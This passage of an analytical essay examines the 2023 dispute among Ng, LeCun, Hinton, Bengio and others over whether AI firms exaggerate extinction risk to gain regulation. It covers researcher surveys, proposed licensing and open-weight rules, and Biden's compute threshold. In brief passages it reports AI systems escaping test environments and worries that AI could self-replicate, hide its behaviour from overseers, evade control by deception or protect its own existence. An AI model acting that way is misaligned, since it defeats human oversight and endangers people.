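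Ng put the danger at one in ten million, which helps explain why he was so ready to look for motives when colleagues talked about it constantly. But he also gave an innocent explanation in the same document. He cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how vivid images make people overestimate unlikely disasters, and thought this could happen even to AI scientists. If so, company executives could overestimate the danger in the same way, and nobody would have to create the fear on purpose.

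Ng has kept up the accusation, though against a narrower group. In August 2026 he told an interviewer that a "handful" of large labs were exaggerating the risks to get regulation that would entrench their position, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). He had written a long thread on opposition to AI that March, and gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026) summarized its main question as how to tell genuine concern from engineered narratives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar accusation in July 2026, calling the end of humanity "complete nonsense" and suggesting that some companies were using safety arguments to secure favourable rules, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Huang sells chips to AI developers, so he has a commercial reason to want fewer limits on AI.

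### Hinton's reply

Hinton answered Ng on X on 31 October. He wrote that Ng was claiming the idea of extinction was "a big-tech conspiracy", and offered one fact against this: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." SiliconANGLE and Hogg (2023), in Fortune, quote the post in the same words.

Hinton had given this reason before the dispute. Fortune (2023) reported at the beginning of May that he had retired from Google so he could speak more freely, and that he had told a conference at MIT that humanity's survival is threatened when "smart things can outsmart us". He had spent decades developing the technology, had reason to think well of it, and had only recently changed his mind. That makes him a better witness than someone who had built a career on warning about AI.

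However, "conspiracy" was Hinton's word. Ng had said that some large companies were creating fear, which doesn't imply that everyone who feared extinction was part of a plan. In the letter, he had already accepted that many such people were sincere. He also knew Hinton's views, since the two had discussed the risks of AI soon after Hinton left Google, according to Analytics India Magazine. So Ng probably wasn't accusing Hinton of anything. But someone who read only the headline about lying, or the quotation about creating fear, could reasonably have taken Ng to mean that the whole idea came from the companies.

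Hinton's example refutes the claim that only people with a commercial interest believe in extinction risk, as does that of Bengio, a university professor. Hinton's example also counts against the idea that the companies invented the fear, because he was better placed than almost anyone to judge the technology for himself.

Hinton's answer is much weaker evidence about whether companies exaggerate. Suppose a burglar-alarm company tells customers that crime is soaring, and a retired police officer with no ties to the company also thinks crime is rising. The officer's honesty is evidence that the worry isn't absurd, but not that the company believes its own advertisements or that it wouldn't have run them anyway. Similarly, Hinton could vouch for himself but not for Microsoft's lobbyists or for executives at Google, which he had left. And if companies were exploiting the fear, a respected scientist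 who sincerely shared it would help them.

Hinton's reply is some evidence against Ng's charge in Google's case, because a company that wanted to frighten governments would have had little reason to make its most famous scientist feel he had to leave before he could speak freely about the danger. The evidence is not very strong, though. Hassabis signed the extinction statement at the end of May while running Google DeepMind, so Google evidently let at least one senior person warn about extinction in public. Hinton may just have wanted to speak without worrying about how his words would affect his employer.

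Ng does not seem to have answered the argument. He posted the photograph of himself at Hinton's retirement party, which had celebrated the same departure from Google that Hinton was now citing against him. LeCun did address Hinton's argument, accepting that Hinton was sincere but arguing that this did not help. Ng and Hinton have stayed on good enough terms to share a stage. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) describes their joint keynote with the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li in Las Vegas in August 2026. Hinton was still worried about losing control of AI, and could now point to recent cases of AI systems escaping from test environments at leading companies.

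### Whittaker and Gomez

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, made a version of the accusation that Hinton's example hardly addresses. She wrote on X that people who call AI an existential threat were pushing a "quasi-religious ideology" that was "unmoored from scientific evidence". Business Insider also quotes her as writing that the ideology "is being leveraged by Big Tech to promote their products/shore up their position".

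Whittaker's account of the fear as an ideology works even if all the believers are sincere. She had earlier told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that "Ghost stories are contagious" and that being afraid is exciting, in a remark that OODA Loop reproduced. On this view, people spread the fear because it is gripping, and large companies then find a use for it. A scientist leaving Google to spread the warning is what she would expect. This is the clearest form of the weak charge, but it is still rude to the believers, and calling a belief quasi-religious doesn't show that it is false.

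Ng expected companies to gain from the fear through licences that kept competitors out. Whittaker thought it also worked partly as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The AI Now Institute, a research group she advised, records that she mocked the extinction statement in May as technology leaders overpromising their product. Her view is in some tension with Ng's complaint that extinction talk was putting students off AI. The same warning might attract investors and discourage students, but neither Ng nor Whittaker measured which effect was larger.

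Whittaker was not defending Meta or open-weight models. Google had pushed her out in 2019, partly because she organised employees against a Pentagon contract, according to Fast Company, which interviewed her in May 2023 about Hinton's resignation. She considered Hinton's alarm a distraction from more pressing threats. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her objection that the most existential arguments imply waiting until the most privileged people are in danger before counting a risk as big enough. She was more concerned about low-wage workers, and about a handful of corporations running important systems with almost no accountability. LeCun also feared a handful of corporations, but Whittaker would probably have counted his employer, Meta, among them.

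Aidan Gomez made the complaint about distraction without accusing anyone of exploiting the fear. Gomez was the chief executive of Cohere, which makes AI tools for businesses, and a co-author of a research paper behind the technology in modern chatbots. Shortly before attending the Bletchley summit, he told the *Guardian* that long-term risks, including existential ones, should be studied but could divert politicians from more immediate harms, such as mass-produced misinformation. Best of AI's *AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses* (2023) dates the article to 29 October. Gomez had been harsher in June, when Mollman's *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use of our time’* (2023) reported his view.

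The point about regulators' limited time, which Ng had passed on in June, applies regardless of who raised the subject of extinction or why. Ng made it again in his Senate statement, where he wrote that Congress and the White House had limited "bandwidth" for AI. But he wrote only that worries about catastrophe "may distract" them, and he named no bill that had been neglected as a result. Such worries might also persuade politicians to spend more time on AI in general.

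The distraction complaint also shows how easy it is to find a motive for anyone. Cohere sold to businesses, so strict rules on misinformation would probably have hurt it less than they would have hurt a company with a public chatbot. A cynic could say, without evidence, that Gomez wanted politicians to concentrate on his competitors' problems, but that suspicion would not show that he was wrong about misinformation.

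## LeCun's charge that independent scientists were helping the lobbyists

Hinton had left Google, so it was hard to accuse him of protecting its business. LeCun had a different complaint about him and any other scientist who warned about extinction but had no company to protect. In his post of 29 October, LeCun told Tegmark that "You, Geoff, and Yoshua are giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research and development.

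LeCun also mentioned "Stuart", meaning Stuart Russell, further down in the full text that *Regulate Us!* reproduces. He listed Russell with the other three as "singular-but-vocal exceptions" among academics, but did not accuse him of supplying ammunition. He claimed that very few of their colleagues believed in the doomsday scenarios.

On 31 October LeCun made the complaint directly to Hinton, in a post that Business Insider quoted the next day. "You and Yoshua are inadvertently helping" people who want AI research kept "under lock and key", he wrote. He said these people hoped to shield their own businesses by outlawing openly published research, code and models. At the end of the post, which DailyAI also quoted, he predicted "bad outcomes in the medium term".

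The word "inadvertently" was new, but LeCun had already implied that Tegmark meant well by telling him that his campaign would have "the exact opposite effect of what you seek". But the same post called the warnings "fear-mongering campaigns", a phrase people don't usually use for warnings they think are sincere. LeCun dropped that phrase in his post to Hinton and wrote "bad outcomes" where he had written "catastrophe" two days earlier. He was now writing to an old colleague, which may explain the gentler wording.

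### Whether sincere scientists should have kept quiet

LeCun objected to what the warnings would cause, so Hinton could not rebut the charge by pointing to his own independence. If anything, Hinton's independence made the warnings more useful to a chief executive who wanted to exploit them.

Suppose an epidemiologist warns about a new virus, and a mask manufacturer uses her warning to lobby for a law that only its own masks satisfy. She has inadvertently helped the manufacturer. She should have kept quiet if the virus is harmless, but she was right to speak if it is dangerous, unless the law does more damage than the virus would have done. She can also campaign against the law while warning people about the virus.

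LeCun thought the risk of extinction was negligible, and his advice makes sense if he was right, but Hinton and Bengio disagreed. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, and thinks public warnings could cut it by a tenth, would lower humanity's chance of survival by half a percentage point by staying silent. The damage to open research would have to be enormous to justify that. LeCun's complaint that the warnings gave lobbyists ammunition could therefore persuade only people who already agreed with him about the danger or the value of openness.

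It does give scientists a reason to be careful about which laws they support, and to object when a company uses their names to argue for a law they think is bad. LeCun could fairly have asked Hinton and Bengio to do that, but he objected to the warnings themselves, which was closer to asking them to be silent.

The complaint also applies to LeCun. If extinction is a real possibility, his reassurances gave an argument to companies that wanted no regulation at all, whatever his motives. Both sides were saying what they believed, and lobbyists could use what either side said. Deciding which side was doing harm requires working out how dangerous AI is.

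### Replies in 2023 and 2024

The press accounts that reproduce LeCun's two posts include no direct reply from Tegmark, Bengio or Russell to the complaint about ammunition, though any of them may have replied on X or elsewhere. On 31 October, Hinton posted sarcastically, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." Whether or not he meant it for LeCun, the post shows that he did not regard a restriction on open release as a harm that might outweigh the warning, so the complaint would not have troubled him.

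Bengio wrote a fuller answer in July 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. By then he was chairing an international scientific report on AI safety with a panel of 30 countries, and he had debated LeCun, whom he calls a friend, many times. He says in the piece that people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks. They gave a different reason from LeCun's, the familiar one that such talk distracted from the harm AI was already doing to human rights.

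Bengio's reply also applies to LeCun's complaint. He said he would understand being asked to stay quiet if the people asking had "a strong argument about the impossibility of catastrophic AI risks", because then he would only be adding noise to the public debate, but he thought they had no such argument. He believed a superhuman AI might come to protect its own existence at human expense, perhaps just because somebody gave it that goal. Like Altman, he argued that even a small chance of disaster deserves attention, and he warned that AI might become superhuman before governments could pass laws and agree on treaties.

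Bengio also disagreed with LeCun about whether the lobbying was for or against regulation. He wrote that the technology lobby had "successfully deflected or watered down attempts at legislation in many countries", and that opponents of regulation often had a financial or personal interest in accelerating AI. He compared them to fossil fuel companies, and to drug makers in the days of thalidomide, who could profit while other people bore the risk.

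This reverses LeCun's accusation and has just as little evidence behind it, since Bengio named no country or bill in that passage. But Bengio's explanation is simpler. Companies ordinarily lobby against rules that would cost them money, whereas LeCun's accusation requires them to lobby for rules on themselves because the rules would hurt others more.

LeCun and Bengio were closer on concentration of power than LeCun's posts suggest. Bengio wanted more regulation to make sure that no single person, corporation or government could abuse very advanced AI. He suggested that governments could force AI companies to put independent scientists, civil society and the international community on their boards. LeCun accused Bengio, among others, of helping companies that were lobbying to protect their business, but those companies would probably have hated this proposal.

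### What AI researchers believed in October 2023

LeCun's claim that "very few" academics believed in the doomsday scenarios is easier to test than most claims in the dispute, because a large survey of AI researchers closed on 24 October, five days before he made it. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, January 2024) reports the results.

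The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Respondents got $50 or a donation to charity. Bengio took part and let the researchers name him, but one response among 2,778 hardly affects a median.

Nearly every respondent answered two questions about extreme outcomes. In one, they said how good or bad the long-run effect would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The possible answers included "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, they gave the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The researchers randomly assigned one of three versions of this second question.

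| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects of such machines | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

On the first question, 38% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. On the others, the share ranged from 41% to 51%, depending on the version.

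Whether this contradicts LeCun depends on what he meant by "believe". If he meant that very few academics expected AI to destroy humanity, he was probably right, because only one in ten respondents gave the extremely bad outcomes even a 25% chance. But he was using the claim to dismiss Hinton and Bengio as isolated, and neither of them needed to think extinction likely to warn about it. Nearly 58% of respondents gave those outcomes at least a 5% chance, which is high enough to justify a warning.

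LeCun could have known this when he wrote. AI Impacts had run a smaller survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, in which 48% gave at least a 10% chance to the extremely bad outcomes. Hinton and Bengio had just published their policy paper with 22 other people, including the eminent Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, so "singular" did not describe them well.

The survey does not show that AI researchers were generally alarmed, either. Half the respondents gave a probability of 5% or less on most versions of the question, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose faster progress and 35% chose slower. Most respondents said that getting AI to do what people really want was a very important problem, or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was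 more valuable to work on than other problems.

In one result quite favourable to LeCun, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. But they may have been thinking of the general public rather than of Hinton. A researcher can consistently believe that most worried people misunderstand the technology and that there is a 5% chance of disaster.

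These answers don't bear on LeCun's other claim about academics, that the vast majority were "massively in favor" of open research, which may well have been true. Academics make their careers by publishing, and someone can strongly support open research while giving extinction a 5% or 10% chance. LeCun presented the two claims together as if they described the same people, but the second was much weaker than the first.

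### Objections to the survey

One objection is that worried people may have been more likely to reply. A researcher who ignored the invitation suggests in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such a survey attracts junior people and those who are "keen to have their voices heard". Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers this objection at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

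Her best evidence is that respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still put the median probability of extinction or something similar at 5%. People who don't care about a topic are unlikely to answer a survey because of it. The median was also at least 5% among both academics and people in industry, which matters because LeCun was talking about academics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the later journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that most demographic groups replied at similar rates.

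This defence raises another problem, because if people who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not reflect much knowledge. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". The table supports him. Respondents gave a higher median for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the first is only one way the second could happen. Different people answered the two versions, but random assignment should have made the groups similar, so the wording must have changed the numbers.

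Dietterich's point is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement of the risk. It matters less for testing LeCun's claim, which was about what his colleagues believed, because people can believe things they have not analysed carefully. Bengio used the figure in much this way, trusting it "to some extent", as one might trust the average long-term forecast of economists. He thought it was a signal but not enough on its own to settle policy.

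More seriously for anyone quoting the survey, "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" includes outcomes in which people survive. AI Impacts accepts that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents put on everyone dying, and that there is some evidence the share is low. The survey therefore shows widespread belief in a real chance of something about as bad as extinction, but it can't show how many researchers feared extinction itself. Press summaries that say "5% chance of extinction" misreport the answers.

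AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, whose members already worry about extinction. Grace agrees that it is reasonable to ask about funding. She replies that money for this work has been easy to find, and that she spent a lot of it on paying respondents, which reduces bias. The survey's design, which anyone can check, is a better guide to bias than guesses about what AI Impacts hoped to find.

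### Surveys since then

The strongest support for LeCun comes from a rival survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers because they suspected that a few powerful voices were dominating public debate. In answer to an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

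That conclusion goes too far. Few people worry most about a house fire, but most homeowners insure against one. A researcher can worry mostly about misinformation and still give extinction a 5% chance, as Portfolio also pointed out. AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison but is probably right about the number, put the response rate at only 4%. The 3% does show that LeCun's opponents were unusual in making extinction their main subject.

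*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts a similar question. Each chose the three kinds of AI risk that most worried them for 2025 to 2030, and no kind of risk was chosen by as many as 30% of them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Centralization of power, LeCun's own great fear, came second with 23.5%, so more experts shared his worry than his exchange with Tegmark might suggest.

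Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), tried to explain the disagreement. It found that 78% of the experts questioned agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that the least concerned tended to know the least about ideas from safety research. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason than sceptics to read about safety.

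AI Impacts published a successor to its survey in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. Only 10% of the people invited replied this time, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Portfolio reports that the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances had risen from 5% to 10%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

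The doubling overstates the change. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents move up. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The researchers also warned that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. Even so, "very few" was harder to defend by the end of 2024 than in October 2023.

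In the same survey, 34% of respondents wanted faster progress over the next five years and 34% wanted slower progress, though the share wanting it much slower had grown from 5% to 9%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. The two surveys may have asked different people different questions, so the difference in results is only weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds.

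## What rules each side asked for, and whether they would have reached open models

On 29 October LeCun told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. The policy proposals that Hinton and Bengio had published five days earlier did not include such a ban. But a few of their clauses, and a blunter clause that Bengio backed on 31 October, would have made it difficult or impossible to publish the weights of a very capable model.

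### What Hinton and Bengio proposed

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made demands of both companies and governments in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). They did not mention open source or model weights, so the last column below is an inference from their wording.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | Likely effect on a company that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use | Major tech companies and public funders | A cost, but no limit on release |
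| Register models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | AI developers, with most scrutiny on the frontier | Paperwork |
| Let regulators test for dangerous capabilities before deployment | Advanced AI systems | Delay before release |
| Accept legal liability for harms a developer could foresee and prevent | Frontier developers and owners | Possible liability for what strangers do with copies |
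| Prepare for licences, pauses, access controls and security against state-level hackers | Exceptionally capable future systems | Probably no release while the measures last |

BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* put the demand for a third of research budgets near the top. This demand would have cost Google, Microsoft and Meta a great deal and did not apply to small competitors, so a company looking for rules to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose it.

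Bengio and colleagues also asked governments to avoid "undue bureaucratic hurdles for small and predictable AI models", to protect academic research and low-risk uses. They wanted the closest scrutiny for a few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. These rules would probably not have affected most open-source developers in 2023. But an exemption for small models would have protected academic research only in part, because few universities can afford to train very large models and their researchers often study ones that companies have published. It would have covered models a university trained itself, but wouldn't have helped if Meta stopped publishing large ones.

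The liability clause is harder to judge. If someone downloads a model, strips out its safeguards and uses it for fraud, a court would have to decide whether the developer could have foreseen and prevented that. Such misuse is easy to foresee, but the only sure way to prevent it may be not to publish the weights, so a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing them.

The proposal in the last row would have restricted open release the most. Bengio and colleagues wrote that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, such as models that could get around human control, and to require security good enough to keep out a foreign state's hackers. A company can't protect weights from spies if it publishes them, so the security requirement would amount to a temporary ban on openly releasing such models. The paper was concerned with future systems,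 and the restrictions were meant to last until adequate protections were ready. But it gave no test for deciding when a model had become exceptionally capable.

Their separate policy supplement seems to have gone further. BetaKit reported that it proposed licensing, a registry, and powers for regulators to audit and pause AI development. These applied to "frontier AI models", which the supplement defined as very capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to put the public at serious risk. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build on.) Because of the word "could", the definition covers many more models than those known to be able to escape human control.

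The definition closely follows one in *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), a paper that OpenAI published on its website on 6 July. Its abstract listed among the special problems of such models the difficulty of stopping their capabilities "from proliferating broadly", as happens when a developer publishes weights. The summary from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concluded that the right regime "may even include licensing requirements". The full paper suggested licensing the deployment of frontier models, and potentially their development, but warned about the risks of overregulation.

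LeCun could have cited this paper, which shows that OpenAI was willing to publish an argument for considering licences, in terms that independent scientists then adopted. But it is poor evidence that OpenAI gave the scientists their opinions, since researchers in a small field often share definitions. The paper also presented licensing as one option among several.

### Registering "open-source copies and derivatives"

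The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, addressed open models more bluntly. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had all co-written the October paper, convened the first meeting near Oxford. In its statement of 31 October, IDAIS (2023) recommended that governments require people to register any model they create, sell or use if its capabilities pass a set threshold, including "open-source copies and derivatives".

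This would have affected far more people than the developer. Suppose Meta publishes a model above the threshold, and a hospital downloads it and trains it further on medical records. The hospital is using a copy and has created a derivative, so it would apparently have to register twice. It would not need permission, and the form may be easy to fill in. But a regulator could enforce the rule only by finding out who had the model, which might require Meta to check the identity of everyone who downloaded it.

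IDAIS also wanted governments to define red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to terminate it immediately, "including all copies", and governments would have to preserve the ability to do this. Nobody can guarantee that copies on thousands of private computers will be shut down. Developers of the most advanced models would also have to satisfy regulators, during training and before deployment, that the system would not cross a red line. This would in effect require them to have a licence.

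So LeCun was right that some of the scientists he named supported rules that would be bad for open models at the frontier. He wrote his post two days before the Oxford statement's date and cited neither the statement nor the October paper. The statement gave no figure for the capability threshold. At a threshold well above GPT-4, the clause would not have affected any open model of 2023, but at the level of GPT-3.5, it might have covered Llama 2 and everything people had built from it.

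Some people worried about extinction wanted much stricter rules. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any AI system. It argued that the cap would not harm most AI research, such as work on cancer detection or trading algorithms, because that research doesn't involve building ever larger general models. The cap would have held Meta and OpenAI to the same maximum model size. It would be strange for a market leader to want this, since competitors could catch up while the leader was barred from training larger models.

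### What LeCun and Ng would accept

LeCun stated his position most clearly on 1 November, in a post that DailyAI reproduced. "Regulating product deployment is fine," he wrote, and he thought it necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance. He opposed regulating research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels".

Ng took a similar view. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that thoughtful regulation would be much better than none, but that given the direction many countries were taking, "we'd be better off with no regulation than what we're getting". 80 Level, which reproduced these remarks, also reported that he saw transparency from technology companies as one step towards good rules. The interview appeared on the day Biden signed his executive order, so Ng can't have been judging its final text.

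On 31 October, Ng and LeCun signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, hosted by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Ng signed for his venture fund and LeCun for Meta. The statement gathered 1,821 signatures. The 82 names at the top include three people from Mistral, a French company that publishes model weights, and two each from Meta and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They also include the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which has often criticized large technology companies. Two signatories worked at Mila, Bengio's institute.

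The Joint Statement proposed no specific rule. Its signatories warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power, but they named no bill or threshold. They asked for investment in openness so that independent researchers could study AI, newcomers could enter the market, and regulators could get tools "to monitor large scale AI systems". They acknowledged disagreeing about how developers should manage and release open-source AI. Someone who wanted Meta to register its largest models could have signed the statement without contradiction. The signatories rejected the idea that tight, proprietary control was the *only* way to prevent large-scale harm, but Bengio and Hinton had not claimed that in their paper.

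Two weeks later, in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), a letter to his newsletter's readers, Ng objected to the part of the EU's draft AI Act that covered companies building foundation models. He praised the Act's treatment of particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications and predicting crime. But he thought it imposed "onerous reporting requirements" on foundation-model developers, including organisations that meant to release their work as open source. This was the best example either LeCun or Ng gave of a proposed law that might cover open models whether or not they were dangerous. The text was still changing, and three weeks later O'Brien reported that EU negotiators were debating an exemption for free and open-source AI components.

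In his Senate statement, Ng instead asked Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out which dangers were realistic. He also wanted the largest platforms to give information to government agencies, academics and journalists. He supported a bill that would require this of social media companies, and thought it should cover any company that delivers content to a large audience.

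Ng proposed that rules should get stricter as an application's risk and number of users grow. A chatbot with 100 million users would face stricter rules than a research project with 100. He compared this to American workplace safety rules, which are stricter for large employers. Like Altman in May, Ng wanted to spare small companies, but he measured size by number of users, whereas Altman had wanted to base the rules on a model's capabilities.

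The number of users is a good measure of the risk from disinformation, which does more damage when more people see it, but not of the dangers that most worried Hinton and Bengio. If a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, a single user might be enough. It also isn't clear how a rule based on reach would apply to a company that publishes weights, since the company may not know how many people use them.

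### Technology and its applications

LeCun and Ng both relied on a distinction between regulating a technology and regulating its applications. Ng explained it to the Senate using electric motors, which can go into a blender, a car or a weapon. Regulators can list the dangers of a blender and set rules for it, but they can't usefully list the dangers of a motor before knowing what it will drive. Similarly, Ng argued that an AI model in a company's datacentre is "essentially a piece of math" and becomes an application only when engineers build it into something like a medical diagnosis tool.

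Ng then used the analogy to argue against rules based on a model's size. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power a dangerous medical device or equipment in a bioweapons lab. Similarly, a small model can give bad medical advice, just as a large one can. Ng was right on this point, because training computation is a poor guide to harms that small models can also cause. A regulator worried about bad medical advice would do better to inspect medical products.

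The distinction works well for a model with one purpose, but it is less clear for a general-purpose one. A motor does nothing until an engineer builds it into a machine, but a user can ask a language model for a recipe, a diagnosis or a computer virus in plain English without anyone building a separate product for each. Meta published one version of Llama 2 for developers to build on and a chat version, which *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as specifically tailored for dialogue. A website that offers the chat version to the public is an application. But if someone runs the same model on her own computer, no company is operating a service for a regulator to inspect, though the law can still punish her if she commits a crime with it.

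Some of the danger may also arise before any application exists. Bengio and colleagues feared that a highly capable system might copy itself across computer networks or hide its behaviour from its overseers. It could do so while its developer was testing it, which Ng counted as part of the technology stage. The escapes from test environments that Hinton pointed to in August 2026 also happened at that stage. A rule that takes effect when a company launches a product would come too late to prevent them.

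Governments already regulate some general-purpose things without waiting to see how people use them. Many control the sale of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer, because it can also be used to make bombs. They can do this because they know fairly well how much of it is dangerous. In 2023 nobody knew AI models' dangers that well, which supports Ng's demand for better estimates of the risk. It also supports a reporting rule, because governments will find it hard to make those estimates without information about the largest models.

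Regulating only applications could also hurt the small companies that Ng wanted to protect. A start-up that builds a medical tool on Llama 2 would have to show that the tool was safe, although Meta trained the model and knows much more about it. If Meta had no duty to test the model or describe its training, the start-up would have to do more of that work itself. This gives some small companies a reason to want rules on foundation models. Ng did not discuss this problem in his Senate statement or in *Keep Open Source Free!*.

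### Musk's reply and the 10^26 threshold

Musk answered Ng's interview on 31 October, in a reply quoted by SiliconANGLE. "Giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars are the risk," he wrote, "not some startup in a garage." If regulators look only at enormous clusters, start-ups that can't afford one are left unregulated, and warning about a danger from AI no longer implies a burden on small competitors.

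This is a good answer to the claim that any safety rule must crush small developers, but a weaker one to the concern about open models. Most small companies that work with open models start from weights that a much larger company trained, such as Meta's Llama 2. A rule that stopped Meta from publishing its models would hurt these companies even if it did not apply to them directly.

The executive order Biden had signed the day before gives a way to test Musk's claim. It required a company to report to the government if it was developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (roughly, additions or multiplications) (Federal Register, 2023). The company had to disclose its training plans, who possessed the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report the cluster. The company did not need permission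 to train or release the model.

Llama 2's training computation is easy to estimate. A language model reads its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction. It then does about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model. The total is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The largest version of Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024), and *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* gives the same figures. So the estimate is:

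6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

The threshold was about 119 times higher than the estimate for Llama 2. The estimate leaves out some computation, such as the extra training for the chat version, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than a hundred for Llama 2 to have reached the threshold. The order also covered clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster could have trained Llama 2 in two hours and 20 minutes, but would have needed more than eleven days to reach the threshold for models.

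The order therefore did not apply to the best-known open model at the time, or to a start-up that adapted it. The threshold was probably above every model that existed then, open or closed. The companies with the most computing power would cross it first, so the rule fits Musk's description well, but LeCun's less so. LeCun complained about "arbitrary limits on computation levels" two days after the order, which only set a level for reporting and set no limits. He may have been thinking of other proposals, such as the worldwide cap.

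But the calculation can't show whether open developers had reason to worry, because a threshold determines who has to comply, and the duty attached to it can change. Congress could have required a licence at the same 10^26 threshold, and licensing was what LeCun and Ng feared most.

The figure could also change, because Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. The order already set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Llama 2 was trained with more than eight times that much computation, and was exempt from the lower threshold only because its training data was ordinary text.

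Open models were also growing quickly. In July 2024, less than nine months after the order, Meta published the weights of a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* puts the training data for Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Within a year, the largest Llama model had gone from less than a hundredth of the threshold to more than a third of it. The rule still did not cover it, but would have covered a model trained with three times as much computation.

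### What the order and the summit had to say about open weights

Biden's order also dealt with open weights directly, in a separate section that imposed no duty on developers. It described widely available weights as having "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", such as the removal of a model's safeguards. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult companies, academics and the public, and to send the president a report with recommendations, which could include voluntary, regulatory and international measures. An open developer could reasonably find this worrying because the government was considering restrictions, although the order had not adopted any.

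Fear of extinction may have had little to do with the order. Its definition of a dangerous model gave three examples of what one might do: make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. Only the last is close to what Hinton and Bengio most feared. Ng wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* that few of the senior American officials he spoke to thought extinction was a realistic risk, and that the subject tended to produce "eye-rolls". If he was right, the companies he accused of creating fear of extinction had persuaded few officials in Washington.

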